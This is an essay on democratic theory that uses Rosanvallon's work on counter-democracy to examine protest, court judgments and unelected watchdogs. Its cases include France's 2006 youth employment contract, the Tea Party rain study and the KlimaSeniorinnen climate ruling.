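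The government did not consult the unions and pushed the law through parliament with an emergency procedure. Eurofound's *Repeal of new employment contract for young people* (2006) describes the opposition that followed. The unions objected to insecure jobs, and student organisations called the contract discrimination against the young. Even the main employers' federation, which wanted much looser labour law, had reservations. A similar contract already existed for smaller firms, and dismissed workers were winning most of their court cases against employers who had used it. Like the car plan, the contract had critics on both sides, although the employers did not march.

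On 7 March, between 400,000 people (the police count) and a million (the unions' count) demonstrated, and on 28 March twice as many did. Two days later the Constitutional Council ruled the contract constitutional. Chirac then announced that he would sign the law because parliament had duly passed it and he thought the contract could create jobs, as DW's *France's Chirac to Sign Controversial Youth Jobs Law* (2006) reported. But he also asked for the trial period to be shortened to one year and for workers to have the right to know why they had lost their jobs.

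A concession like this can split a blocking coalition, but this one failed because the unions and student groups had already agreed not to negotiate until the government withdrew the contract. They brought out similar crowds on 4 April. On 10 April Chirac and Villepin announced they would replace the contract with measures to help struggling young people into work, according to JURIST's *French CPE labor law to be ‘replaced’* (2006). The National Assembly voted for the repeal two days later.

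Parliament, the Constitutional Council and the president had all let the law through, so the protests are the most likely reason for the reversal. Public opinion probably also contributed, since polls showed the contract was increasingly unpopular and DW reported Villepin's approval rating as 25%.

The protesters clearly won exactly what they had demanded, but they had much less influence over the measures that replaced the contract. These added €150 million in tax exemptions to the roughly €15 billion that France already spent on subsidies for youth employment, an increase of 1%. Eurofound notes that the unions said little about them and considered them hardly significant. The repeal also did not affect the contract for smaller firms, which had the same two-year trial period and had already covered 350,000 hirings.

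### Measuring the effect of a protest

The effect of protests is hard to measure, because the anger that leads people to protest might have changed politicians' minds anyway. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to separate the effect of protests from the effect of that anger. It studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and big government. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended Tea Party rallies in 542 counties.

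Rain roughly halved attendance at some of the rallies. The team compared rainy counties with dry ones that had a similar chance of rain at that time of year, and adjusted for population, income and past voting. Rain on a particular day has nothing to do with a county's politics, and the two groups had voted similarly in 2008, so any later difference between them probably came from the rallies.

In the 2010 House of Representatives elections, an average of 15% of the population voted Republican, and the share was about one percentage point higher in dry counties than in rainy ones. The Democratic vote hardly differed. If the rain mattered only because it kept protesters away, each extra protester brought the Republicans about 12 more votes. Sitting House members also moved to the right where the weather had been good, casting about one more conservative vote in 2010 out of the 24 that the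 American Conservative Union, a lobbying group, used to rate them.

The figure of 12 votes is less certain than the overall effect of the weather. Dry rallies also got more newspaper coverage, and sunshine may have made them livelier, so some of those votes may not be due to attendance. To test the overall effect, the team repeated the comparison using rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and no date produced an effect as large.

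Madestam and colleagues think that the rallies changed people's views and helped build a movement, because people who met there went on to organise locally. The effect on members' votes did not fade, as it should have if the rallies had worked by showing politicians what the public already thought. A crowd kept small by rain is poor evidence of local opinion, and politicians should have corrected any false impression as they learned more. In October 2010, strong support for the Tea Party was about six percentage points higher in districts where the first rallies had been dry, and the rallies held a year after the first ones were about twice as large in counties where the first had been dry.

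On average, only 0.16% of a county's population attended the protests in 2009, which supports Rosanvallon's point about intensity. The results are weaker evidence that protesters can stop a particular decision. Their influence built up over eighteen months, largely through an election, and meanwhile Congress passed President Obama's health care law, which the movement strongly opposed.

### From resistance to negative politics

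People claimed a right to resist their rulers long before they claimed a right to vote. Medieval writers accepted the maxim that what concerns everyone must be approved by everyone, but had no procedure for approval in mind. They assumed a prince had the people's consent as long as nobody opposed him, and they debated when it was right to kill a tyrant.

Later thinkers looked for ways to resist rulers without revolt. In 1603 the political theorist Johannes Althusius proposed elected guardians who would check the ruler as a normal part of government. He called them ephors, after the magistrates of ancient Sparta. During the French Revolution, Hérault de Séchelles proposed an elected national jury to which citizens could appeal against oppression by the legislature or the executive. The revolutionary assembly rejected it in 1793, partly because members feared a rival to the legislature. Robespierre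 called giving resistance a legal form "the ultimate refinement of tyranny," a position that left citizens no option between obedience and revolt.

The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte went furthest, designing in 1796–97 a body of ephors who could suspend the entire government. Nobody could run for the post, and ephors could have no family ties or friendships with members of the executive. Fichte later doubted that the plan would work.

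In the nineteenth century, the power to refuse developed mostly outside constitutions. Workers who felt that the vote had changed little for them went on strike. In parliaments, organised oppositions forced governments to justify their actions. The French politician François Guizot argued in 1821 that an opposition needs "a system and a future", because it will have to govern if it wins. Individuals also refused on moral grounds, from Henry David Thoreau, who would not pay taxes that supported a war with Mexico, to Soviet dissidents.

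Rosanvallon distinguishes critical sovereignty from merely negative sovereignty. People exercise critical sovereignty when they refuse something because they have an idea of how things ought to be, and their refusal makes those in power explain themselves. Merely negative sovereignty is refusal without any such idea. For example, an opposition party exercises the critical kind if it votes against a budget and publishes an alternative, but the merely negative kind if it votes against every budget just to bring the government down.

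Rosanvallon believes that the critical kind has declined as unions and parties have weakened and class divisions have blurred. He says it has been replaced by negative politics, in which voters mainly remove governments instead of choosing a direction, and he considers populism the extreme form of this. His evidence is mixed. He notes that French voters had thrown out every government since 1981, but in 2007, the year after the French edition of his book, they kept the right in power. In the United States, the share of campaign advertising budgets spent on attacks rose from about 20% in the early 1980s to 50% in the 1988 presidential race. But he also reports that about 90% of members of Congress who sought re-election were winning.

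The French protesters of 2006 don't fit neatly into either category. They were defending the principle that employers should have to give a reason for dismissing someone, so their refusal was not purely negative. But they had no common plan for young people who could not find work.

### When silence counts as consent

If citizens use their power mainly to refuse, officials may assume that citizens approve of everything they have not refused. Medieval princes could assume this, and Rosanvallon finds the same assumption in modern democracies. His clearest example is the tacit election, which Britain introduced in 1872. When only one candidate stands, the candidate takes the seat without a vote. A single rival could force a vote, but running for office takes money and supporters, so the lack of a rival does not show that voters are content.

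People keep quiet for many reasons besides agreement. The issue may seem too small to protest. Some people oppose a decision but fear losing an argument with the officials who made it. Others stay home because of rain, as in the rainy counties of 2009. A member of Congress who judged local opinion by the size of that day's crowd could easily have concluded that people were content when the weather had kept them away. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it assumes that people who keep using its model must approve of the model's values.

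Silence is better evidence of consent when people know about a decision, can object without much trouble and expect someone to listen. But only a minority of people in the OECD's survey felt they had a say, so many of those who stay quiet may think objecting is pointless.

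## What does a verdict do that a vote does not?

Protesters can stop a government from doing something, but they have little to block when their complaint is that it has done nothing. Blocking a decision also leaves open whether anyone was at fault, while judgment ends with an answer to that question. The French students who defeated the first-employment contract got rid of a law, but nobody had to rule on whether Villepin had been wrong to propose it.

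Rosanvallon (2008), in *The people as judge*, calls judgment a radical extension of oversight and argues that much of it happens outside the courts. Experts judge when they decide that a policy has failed, and so does an opposition party when it builds a case against the government. The only penalty in such cases may be a damaged reputation. An election is also partly a trial, because voters who refuse a mayor a second term are judging the mayor's first term.

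### Citizens who tried their rulers

Aristotle defined a citizen as someone who takes part in judging as well as in holding office. In Athens, about 6,000 citizens met in the Assembly thirty or forty times a year, while juries of 201, 401 or 501 citizens, drawn by lot, heard mostly political cases. Any citizen could swear that an Assembly decree was unconstitutional, which might mean only that it was bad for the city. The man who had proposed the decree then stood trial, even if the Assembly had approved it unanimously. This let the Athenians correct their own mistakes, on the theory that a clever speaker had misled them. Rosanvallon adds that a trial gave the losers of a vote a second hearing, though he grants that Athenians sometimes brought extreme charges against leaders they had tired of.

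England's House of Commons began impeaching royal officials in 1376. The jurist Edward Coke revived the procedure in the 1620s to punish ministers for their policies as well as their crimes. In 1624 Parliament impeached the Lord Treasurer, Lionel Cranfield, who had taken public money and also authorised monopolies. The Commons had no confidence in him, although the king still did. The vote of no confidence later allowed Parliament to remove ministers without putting their lives at risk.

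American states, starting with Oregon in 1908, gave voters the recall. If enough voters sign a petition, usually about a quarter of those registered, a special vote decides whether an official stays in office. Rosanvallon regards this as closer to a trial than an election, because voters judge one person's record and the petitions read like indictments. In 1917, petitioners in Oakland, California, accused their mayor of buying an $85 chair, giving his son a $1,500 job, and having no constructive ideas. Rosanvallon calls the recall a degraded hybrid because it mixes misconduct with unpopularity.

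Jurors in ordinary criminal trials have judged the law along with the accused. In early nineteenth-century France, nearly 40% of prosecutions for violent crime ended in acquittal, while jurors were much harder on property crimes. In 1832 the legislature tried to reduce acquittals by letting juries find mitigating circumstances, which lowered the sentence. By 1840 about 68% of verdicts in the criminal courts mentioned them. Some American juries refused to enforce fugitive slave laws. Jurors were in effect amending, one case at a time, laws that elected representatives had passed. This could protect people from a cruel law, but the protection depended on whom the jurors pitied.

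### When nobody is clearly responsible

Rosanvallon thinks people have turned to the courts partly because governments respond less to what voters want, and partly because it has become hard to tell who made a decision (pp. 228–229). Suppose a school roof collapses. The ministry had cut the repair budget, the region had postponed an inspection, and the town had hired a builder who used poor steel. Each can blame the others, which the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. A parent angry with all of them has one vote in each election, and must weigh the roof against taxes, crime and everything else. A court can question the people involved one by one, make them produce their records and decide what each did wrong.

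Weak political institutions add to the demand for court verdicts. Rosanvallon argues that in France the president was practically unaccountable and parliament was too weak to make up for it. In Italy, judges took on a political role because the parties could not regulate themselves. This is more an interpretation than a measurement of how many grievances have moved from elections to the courts.

A court may also be unable to hold anyone liable when many parties contributed to a harm. If a claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant, each contributor can reply that the others would have caused it anyway. AI developers may also try this defence when other companies have adapted their models. Climate change is an extreme example, since greenhouse gases come from every country and from activities as ordinary as heating a house.

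### The KlimaSeniorinnen in court

An association of older Swiss women, the KlimaSeniorinnen, argued that Switzerland was violating their human rights by doing too little about climate change, which brings heatwaves that are especially dangerous at their age. The federal environment department and two Swiss courts rejected their complaint without examining whether the country's policy was adequate. The association and four individual women then went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which ruled for the association on 9 April 2024. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the judges asked whether Switzerland had done its own part, and did not require proof that there would have been no harm without Swiss emissions.

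Rosanvallon draws five contrasts between judging and voting, and the case illustrates them all, some better than others. One is that the accused have to justify themselves. A candidate can be vague about climate policy and still win, but the Swiss government had to explain why it had never set a carbon budget, a limit on the total carbon dioxide the country could still emit. It replied that there was no established method for calculating one and that its existing policy was similar in approach. The association had nevertheless estimated that, if the remaining emissions were shared equally among everyone in the world, Switzerland would use up its share by around 2034 under its current plans. That share gave only a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. The judges were not convinced that a country could regulate emissions effectively without quantifying them, and noted that Germany's constitutional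 court had already rejected the claim that a national budget was impossible to calculate.

A court also has to decide. Politicians can often postpone a difficult choice, but a French judge who refuses to rule because the law is unclear can be prosecuted. A judge can still avoid settling a dispute by finding that the claimants have no right to bring the case, as the Swiss courts did. The Strasbourg judges held unanimously that the Swiss courts had violated the association's right of access to a court, which includes the right to have a dispute settled. But they rejected the four women's individual complaints on similar grounds, because the women did not meet the especially strict test for victim status.

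A judgment looks back on something already done, while elections are largely about promises. Rosanvallon follows the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that the meaning of an event becomes clear only when it is over, so a spectator can understand it better than the people taking part. Swiss law had required a 20% cut in emissions by 2020 compared with 1990, but the average cut between 2013 and 2020 was about 11%, and no later promise could change that. Switzerland's failure to regulate emissions from 2025 to 2030 was harder to treat as a completed act, because parliament was still working on a new law. The judges therefore assessed Swiss law as it stood on 14 February 2024. Parliament passed a revised law on 15 March, so the judgment was already out of date in one respect when the court delivered it in April.

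Judges also work in front of an audience. Jeremy Bentham called the courtroom a "theatre of justice", and architects during the French Revolution placed spectators prominently in courtrooms but at the edges of parliamentary chambers. In *On the road with the KlimaSeniorinnen*, Kaminski (2026) recalls the celebration when the women gathered in Strasbourg to hear the result. Parliaments also debate in public, but a trial is easier to follow because it has two sides, one dispute and an ending.

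Finally, a verdict turns a particular case into an example. A legislature writes general rules and a government manages particular situations, and Rosanvallon sees judgment as connecting the two. The Strasbourg judges used a complaint about Switzerland to list what they would expect of every state in the Convention system, including a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality and interim targets. The ruling was the first by an international court against a state on human rights grounds for doing too little about the climate, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*. Campaigners often choose cases that could set an example. French unions did so in the nineteenth century to influence labour law, and Rosanvallon calls such litigants "shadow legislators".

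### What followed the verdict

The judges declared that Switzerland had violated the Convention but ordered it only to pay the association €80,000 for its costs. They said the issues were too complex for them to prescribe particular measures, and left that choice to Switzerland under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments.

Swiss reactions to the judgment ranged from celebration to calls to leave the Convention system (Oxford Human Rights Hub, *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen*). In August 2024 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, said that the country already met the judgment's requirements on climate policy. It relied largely on laws that lawmakers had adopted before the ruling, as International IDEA points out. The Committee of Ministers later invited Switzerland to consider an independent climate council, and the government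 refused on 30 September 2026. Boillet and Blattner (2026), in *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, see the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance. On 4 December the Committee again asked Switzerland to clarify how it would comply and warned that the country might miss its 2030 targets (Ticinonews, *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della CEDU*, 2026). The Committee has kept the case open and will return to it by December 2027 (Ziegler, *Council of Europe wants Switzerland to act on ECHR climate ruling*, 2026).

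An earlier Dutch case had a clearer result. The Urgenda Foundation, an environmental group, sued the Netherlands over its plan to cut emissions by 20% by 2020, in line with a European target. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order for a 25% cut but left the government to decide how to make it (*Dutch State to reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 25%*). International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands* links several measures to the litigation. The government had a coal plant closed in 2019 instead of 2024, and in 2020 it doubled that year's budget for green energy subsidies to €4 billion.

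The Netherlands met the target in 2020, but emissions rose after the Covid-19 lockdowns and the reduction slipped below 25%, so the pandemic probably explains part of the initial success. The number and deadline nevertheless made it easy to see whether the government had obeyed. The Dutch claimants also won in a national court, whose orders are harder for a government to reinterpret than a declaration from Strasbourg.

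### Do judges displace voters?

The KlimaSeniorinnen won the Council of Europe's Prize for Democratic Innovation in autumn 2026 for their climate lawsuit (Ziegler, 2026, *Elderly Swiss women win European prize for landmark climate case*). Critics of judicial power might find it odd to give a democracy prize for this lawsuit, because Swiss voters had rejected a law in June 2021 that was meant to halve emissions by 2030, and the judges then held Switzerland responsible for the resulting gap in its legislation.

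The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the best-known argument against letting judges overrule elected legislatures on questions of rights. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) imagines a society whose legislature and courts work reasonably well and whose citizens care about rights but disagree in good faith about what those rights require. Somebody has to settle the disagreement, and Waldron thinks the arguments about whether judges would give better answers are inconclusive. Judges give reasons, but these often concern the wording of a text or an earlier case more than the moral question that divides people.

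Waldron thinks fairness decides the matter. Citizens choose their legislators with equal votes, and the legislators then decide by majority. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, so a court doesn't replace voting with reason. Far fewer people vote in a court, and ordinary citizens have no comparable say in who they are. A majority decision about rights is not always tyranny, since the people who lose the vote may not be the people whose rights are at stake.

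The Swiss case makes this objection hard to dismiss. Citizens rejected the 2021 law in a referendum, and sixteen of seventeen judges later found the result inadequate. The Swiss government said voters had rejected only the proposed means and still accepted the need to cut emissions. The judges likewise gave states wide freedom over means and much less over aims. But if voters keep rejecting the means, the country will miss the aim, so the distinction doesn't remove the conflict.

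Richard Fallon replies to Waldron that some mistakes are worse than others, in an exchange that Hutchinson (2008) discusses in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting the innocent is worse. If violating a right is similarly worse than protecting one too generously, it makes sense to give both courts and legislatures a veto. This argument best supports rulings that stop a government from harming someone. It gives less support to rulings that tell a government to do more, particularly when the necessary taxes and restrictions may affect other people's rights.

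Dixon, another legal scholar, accepts much of Waldron's argument but defends a weaker kind of review, in which the court does not have the final word. Waldron mainly objects to the stronger kind, in which judges can strike down a law or refuse to apply it. The Strasbourg court could not do either to a Swiss law, although its judgment legally binds Switzerland. Such a ruling can bring a neglected problem back to the legislature without dictating the solution.

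The Strasbourg judges noted that future generations will bear much of the burden of climate change and cannot take part in today's decisions. This also weakens the argument from equal votes, because a legislature elected by the living less clearly treats everyone affected as an equal. It does not make judges the representatives of future generations, and the association itself was acting for living members.

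Rosanvallon describes judgment as one of several ways in which a society acts on itself (p. 247), and he rejects the idea of a contest between judges and the people. He says that voters keep the last word (p. 242). Voters have sometimes used it to re-elect politicians convicted of corruption, often because those politicians had done them favours. His argument is most convincing for Athens, where the jurors were ordinary citizens, and less so for Strasbourg, where professional judges need another basis for their authority, such as impartiality. He is right about the last word in the Swiss case, though, since the government and parliament still decide what to do and voters can challenge a new climate law. What the KlimaSeniorinnen gain from winning their case therefore depends largely on the Swiss state.

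## Can people nobody elected confer legitimacy?

The judges in Strasbourg could point to a treaty that Switzerland had signed, but most watchdogs have nothing similar. Nobody elects a newspaper's reporters or a campaign group's staff, and no law appoints them to watch the government on everyone's behalf. They are still free to criticise it, but it is harder to say whether their criticism or approval can give a government any right it would otherwise lack.

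### The journalist without a mandate

French journalists claimed public standing almost as soon as they were free to print. Rosanvallon quotes Camille Desmoulins, who called journalism a magistracy during the Revolution, and Jean-Paul Marat, who told the representatives of the Paris Commune that he was the people's eye and they were at best its little finger. While political rights remained insecure, few people noticed that this claim made journalists the rivals of elected deputies. The conflict came into the open under Napoleon III, who had seized power in a coup on 2 December 1851 but also restored universal male suffrage. His supporters used the authority of the ballot box to justify restricting the press.

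Adolphe Granier de Cassagnac, one of the regime's chief ideologues, argued that the constitution delegates at least some authority to every regular public power but none to the press. The law limits the number of public powers and what each may do, but it neither limits the number of newspapers nor defines their role. In his view, newspapers tried to control elections and influence the assembly's debates, though they had no right to elect anyone and no seat in the assembly. He wrote in 1860 that the press, if left alone, would become "a complete and flagrant usurpation of public authority". He thought money made this worse, because a newspaper was a capitalist company that hired clever writers to serve its own interests.

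Censors usually argue that a free press threatens public order, but Granier de Cassagnac's argument would apply even to a newspaper that never caused trouble, as the political theorist Greg Conti points out in a chapter of *Pierre Rosanvallon's Political Thought* (Flügel-Martinsen, Martinsen and colleagues, 2019). That makes it awkward for democrats, and Napoleon III's republican opponents never developed a proper answer. They attacked the coup and the loss of liberties, but according to Rosanvallon they found nothing wrong with the regime's democratic justification. He sees the same reasoning in the lasting French suspicion of associations that want a political role.

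The argument is mistaken because influence is different from authority. Like any other citizen, a journalist who persuades people to vote against a minister does not gain any of the minister's powers. Voters also need information that the government would prefer to keep from them, and an independent press can help elections work by supplying it, as local radio did with Brazil's audit reports. Conti complains that Rosanvallon never explains precisely how elections and a free press depend on each other, and thinks Rosanvallon is too hard on the Bonapartists as a result.

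Part of the objection still holds. Citizens have equal votes, but a rich newspaper owner who reaches a million readers has far more influence than a tenant. A journalist's freedom to persuade people also does not show that the journalist speaks for them. Newspapers can criticise a government without a mandate, but they need something more for their verdict to make that government legitimate.

An earlier group of French liberals, the doctrinaires, made the opposite mistake. François Guizot and his allies valued newspapers as a way for government and society to inform each other. Conti describes how they used this idea to play down the vote, since giving every citizen a ballot seemed less urgent if the press already gave everyone a consultative voice. They supported a very restrictive property qualification for voting. Anyone who claims that public scrutiny gives people a say can likewise use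 that claim as an excuse for not giving them a larger one.

### Three sources of legitimacy

Rosanvallon's reply to Granier de Cassagnac first concedes that an organisation can earn what he calls utilitarian legitimacy by doing something useful, but he considers this a long way from political legitimacy. A charity may run the best night shelter in a city and have everyone's gratitude, but that does not entitle it to set the city's housing budget or to announce what homeless people want. To be politically legitimate, a body also needs generality, his word for what makes a power everyone's and not a faction's. He finds three forms of it (pp. 112–115).

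| Kind of legitimacy | What makes it general | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Social-procedural | Numbers: a majority stands in for everyone | Universal suffrage |
| Impartiality | Independence: an equal distance from all the parties | Courts and independent authorities |
| Substantial | Values or reasons that everyone recognises | Various private authorities, such as charities and religious institutions |

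The vote is the most recent of these sources of legitimacy. The idea that rulers must conform to shared values goes back to governments that claimed a place in a sacred order, and impartiality developed from medieval efforts to define power as a kind of judging. Granier de Cassagnac left out these older sources when he treated the vote as the only one.

No watchdog can claim the legitimacy of numbers. An association may have a million members, but they chose to join, and people who dislike it had no chance to vote against it. A watchdog can claim impartiality if no group owns it and it keeps its distance from everyone involved. A newspaper owned by a steel company will struggle to claim impartiality when it reports on steel tariffs, so Granier de Cassagnac's complaint about money still has some force. Campaigners take sides by definition, but they can appeal to values that nearly everyone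 accepts. A group that exposes torture in a prison does not have to poll the public first. Its claim would be weaker if people agreed on the value but disagreed about what it required, as Waldron thinks they often do about rights.

The press is a special case because it is supposed to express public opinion as well as watch the government. Opinion is always more varied than any one account of it, so no newspaper can claim to embody it. Rosanvallon finds generality only in the press as a whole, and only while it stays open and diverse. He contrasts it with the patriotic societies of the French Revolution, which also watched the authorities but were fairly closed and disciplined their own members. Some eventually claimed a right to override the voters.

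Rosanvallon thinks watchdogs have more legitimacy than they used to, partly because majorities have less. When few people could vote, the minority usually meant a ruling class, and the majority could be seen as the whole people. Now a minority is often an oppressed group, so outvoting it confers less legitimacy. Parties also used to offer clear programmes, so a vote for a party was in effect a vote for its policies. Today's winners face many decisions that nobody could foresee on election day. Winning the vote still puts them in office, but they have to establish the legitimacy of their policies afterwards, case by case (pp. 116–117).

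### Legitimacy begins to resemble trust

This is hard to reconcile with the introduction to the same book, where Rosanvallon makes legitimacy purely a product of voting. Suppose a mayor wins a fair election and then sells the town park to a friend's company for half its value. By the introduction's definition, the mayor is still fully legitimate and has only lost residents' trust. By the later chapter's account, the sale is illegitimate even though the mayor holds office legitimately. Judging the office and the decision separately removes only part of the conflict, because Rosanvallon treats concern for the common good as part of trust in the introduction but as part of legitimacy in the later chapter.

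In *The Decentering of Democracies*, the introduction to his next book, *Democratic Legitimacy*, Rosanvallon resolves the problem by giving up the narrow definition. He argues that elected governments have always relied on two fictions: that the majority is the whole people, and that election day covers the whole term of office. During the twentieth century, states reinforced the legitimacy of elections with a civil service that recruited by competitive examination and claimed to serve the general interest. He thinks this arrangement began to fail in the 1980s. Majority rule is still necessary for reaching decisions, but he now calls it an empirical convention whose legitimacy is imperfect and must be strengthened by other kinds.

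He describes three of these other kinds. An institution has the legitimacy of impartiality when nobody can take it over, as with an electoral commission that treats every party alike. It has the legitimacy of reflexivity when it subjects a decision to further expressions of the public will, as when a constitutional court compares a new law with the constitution. The legitimacy of proximity comes from attention to particular people, and no institution specialises in it. After a flood, an official who goes from house to house and listens may earn it even if the compensation is modest.

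All three depend on conduct, so nobody acquires them permanently. A court loses its impartiality if its judges start to favour one party, and even an impartial court needs the public to recognise its impartiality. Legitimacy of this kind looks much more like trust, and Rosanvallon already calls it an invisible institution here. The older distinction between legitimacy and trust is still clearer for working out what scrutiny can give an unelected power.

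*Democratic Legitimacy* also offers citizens' watchdogs less support than it seems to. Its main examples are constitutional courts and independent regulators. Rosanvallon explains that legislatures set up some regulators to check a partisan executive, and that executives set up others to restore their own credibility. Unlike a newspaper or a campaign group, a regulator can therefore answer Granier de Cassagnac by pointing to the law that created it. Rosanvallon puts the work of newspapers and campaign groups in a separate sphere of citizen activity.

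### What scrutiny can do for a power

Even a watchdog with a strong claim to legitimacy may be unable to confer any on the body it watches. A private company might run a town's only water supply without the residents ever having chosen it. Independent inspectors test the water, reporters read the accounts and a residents' group challenges price rises. Their scrutiny might authorise the company to run the supply, justify some of its decisions, show that it deserves trust, or withdraw the town's support.

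It is difficult to see how the inspectors could authorise the company. They may report clean water and honest accounts, but nobody asked them who should decide which households go short in a drought. A good report is not a reason for this company to decide rather than the town council. Rosanvallon does not argue otherwise, since he has elected governments in mind.

Rosanvallon's argument does more to show how scrutiny could justify particular decisions. If an election cannot settle whether each policy serves the common good, public challenge is a reasonable way to test it. Suppose the company plans to cut off water to the town's allotments during a drought. It publishes its reasons and will drop the plan if hydrologists or gardeners show that those reasons are mistaken. If the plan survives this challenge, it is better justified than before. But his argument mainly establishes that decisions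 need some justification beyond the vote. Whether watchdogs can supply it depends on whether the company has to answer them and whether they could change its mind.

Outside scrutiny can also raise trust in people who hold power by showing that they deserve it. In Brazil, mayors whose audits found no corruption did better at the polls in places with local radio. But being trustworthy does not give anyone a right to rule, just as an honest neighbour who would run the water supply well has no right to take it over.

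People don't need a mandate to withdraw support. Hervé Gaymard lost his post as minister over an apartment without any voter removing him, and the French students did not need permission to reject the employment contract. But the residents do not give the company their support just by falling silent.

### Audits before elections

Rosanvallon also makes a historical argument that gives oversight a larger role. In the medieval towns of Auvergne, guilds demanded that auditors from outside the ruling group examine the town accounts, and in some places ordinary citizens won the right to read them. Guild members saw themselves as regulators before they saw themselves as sharing in sovereignty. In Italian towns, citizens regularly investigated the administration of the podestà, the chief magistrate.

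Some villages elected the officials who handled their common business, some drew lots or took turns, and some let the current officials pick their successors. Almost all of them made these officials report to the assembled community, and their rules for public audits were usually far stricter and more formal than their rules for appointments. Rosanvallon concludes that oversight was the true test of legitimacy (pp. 76–78).

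A simpler explanation for the strict rules is that people write them where they expect cheating. A sports club may find its treasurer by asking who is willing and still require two signatures on every cheque, but nobody thinks the signatures entitle the treasurer to the job. The village officials were also carrying out decisions that residents had been able to discuss together. Residents who took part had already helped make the policy, and the audit checked whether officials had followed it.

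Athens filled most of its offices by lot. Rosanvallon calls this a weak form of democratic legitimation and thinks that oversight mattered more. Overseers, auditors and other officials examined the conduct of everyone who held public office or handled public money, so it mattered less who held the post. Aristotle thought Sparta's elders were corrupt because nobody could hold them to account. But besides auditing officials, Athenians also sat in the Assembly that made the decisions.

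Auvergne is a better test, because the guilds there were outside the ruling group. They could restrain the aldermen by examining the accounts, and Rosanvallon thinks this led residents to see themselves as citizens. He offers no evidence that the inspections gave the aldermen a right to govern. For the guilds, oversight looks more like a step towards sharing power than a substitute for it.

French reformers later tried to give citizen overseers an official mandate. In 1848 the socialist Pierre Leroux proposed a national jury of 300 citizens, drawn by lot, to monitor and judge elected representatives. This would have met Granier de Cassagnac's objection, since the constitution would have given the jury its authority. The drafters of the Second Republic's constitution did not seriously consider his plan or similar ones from other reformers.

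### Authors and editors

*Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit 2002) explains more exactly how elections and public challenges fit together. Philip Pettit is a philosopher in the republican tradition, which defines freedom as not being under anyone's arbitrary power. He thinks democracy exists to make governments follow public reasons, meaning considerations that everyone in a society accepts as relevant to policy. A government can fail by overlooking a policy that those reasons support (a false negative) or by adopting one that serves only a faction (a false positive). Elections reduce false negatives because candidates compete to propose policies. Challenges from citizens reduce false positives, including policies that a majority imposes on a minority for its own benefit.

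Pettit compares voters to an author, and people who challenge decisions to newspaper editors. Editors sometimes control an article by cutting or rejecting it, and they have some control when writers censor themselves to avoid trouble. They also have what Pettit calls virtual control over an article they leave untouched, because they could have stopped it and so share responsibility for it.

Virtual control comes close to the idea that citizens lend their authority to whatever they don't challenge. But Pettit requires that challengers be able to trigger an impartial and effective ruling and have some prospect of winning. The townspeople would have virtual control over their water company only if a complaint could lead to a hearing that might overturn the company's decision.

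Pettit presents contestation as one of two dimensions of democracy, so it was never meant to work alone. People who contest decisions act as editors, and editors need an author. He allows that editors sometimes become something like co-authors, and a hearing on a bad plan may well produce a better one, but he thinks the two roles have different purposes. The townspeople could remove the worst clauses from the water company's rules and still never see the policies they would have thought of themselves. Outsiders who can criticise a model specification but had no part in writing it are in the same position.

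In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) continues to resist purely electoral definitions, defining democracy by the goal of empowering ordinary people. Pettit (2024) also argues that liberal theories that add unelected checks do not explain how the people could control bodies such as courts. Anyone who relies on unelected checks, including watchdogs, faces this difficulty. If the water inspectors become too friendly with the company, the residents need some way to challenge the inspectors.

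Rosanvallon says his conclusions are close to Pettit's, but the two disagree about trust. Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) combines systematic contestation with a vision of civility and trust between state and society. Pettit holds that vigilance need not come from distrust, and that people can watch someone closely because they trust that person and expect a great deal of them. Rosanvallon suspects this is the weakest point in Pettit's argument (p. 120, note 26), and he treats distrust as the basis of a constructive politics.

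Ordinary experience supports Pettit up to a point, since a patient may trust a surgeon and still want a second opinion. Rosanvallon better explains why people demand outside inspectors, which they seldom do when they suspect nothing. Trust and distrust can also work together, as they do in Jeremy Bentham's political theory according to *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017). Citizens may set up an audit because they distrust anyone who might become mayor, and the audit may then give them good reason to trust the current mayor.

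In *The Life and Death of Democracy* (2009), the political theorist John Keane argues that a new form, monitory democracy, has been developing since 1945, after the assemblies of the ancient world and the parliaments of the modern one. In his account, human rights organisations, citizens' juries and many other bodies now monitor power inside and outside the state, and elections have lost their central place. This account usefully covers companies and international organisations that nobody elects, but monitoring could become universal without giving any of them a right to decide.

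### Speaking for people who did not choose you

Granier de Cassagnac's objection returned in 2000, when *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?" Protesters had been disrupting the meetings of bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the World Bank, and said they were acting for the world's poor. The magazine doubted it, partly because higher labour standards might drive factories out of poor countries. Montanaro, in *Who Elected Oxfam?*, takes the question seriously but does not accept that only an election can make someone a representative. Martin Luther King represented African Americans far beyond his own congregation, though no electorate had authorised him.

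Montanaro also points out that elections can be clumsy. One vote has to convey a voter's opinion on every item in a party's platform. Under first-past-the-post rules, a winning coalition may have the support of less than half the voters. International bodies make decisions that affect many people who have no vote over them.

In Montanaro's account, people represent others when they claim to speak for them and the relevant decision-makers accept the claim. The World Bank accepted Oxfam's claim when it included the charity in talks on debt relief. This made Oxfam a representative but did not make it legitimate, and powerful bodies may prefer the critics they find easiest to deal with. The European Commission consults many such groups without requiring them to show that they represent anyone. King and Malcolm X both claimed to speak for African Americans, and no ballot could settle which of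 them did. Montanaro also warns that an organisation may feel more obligation to its donors than to the people it claims to represent.

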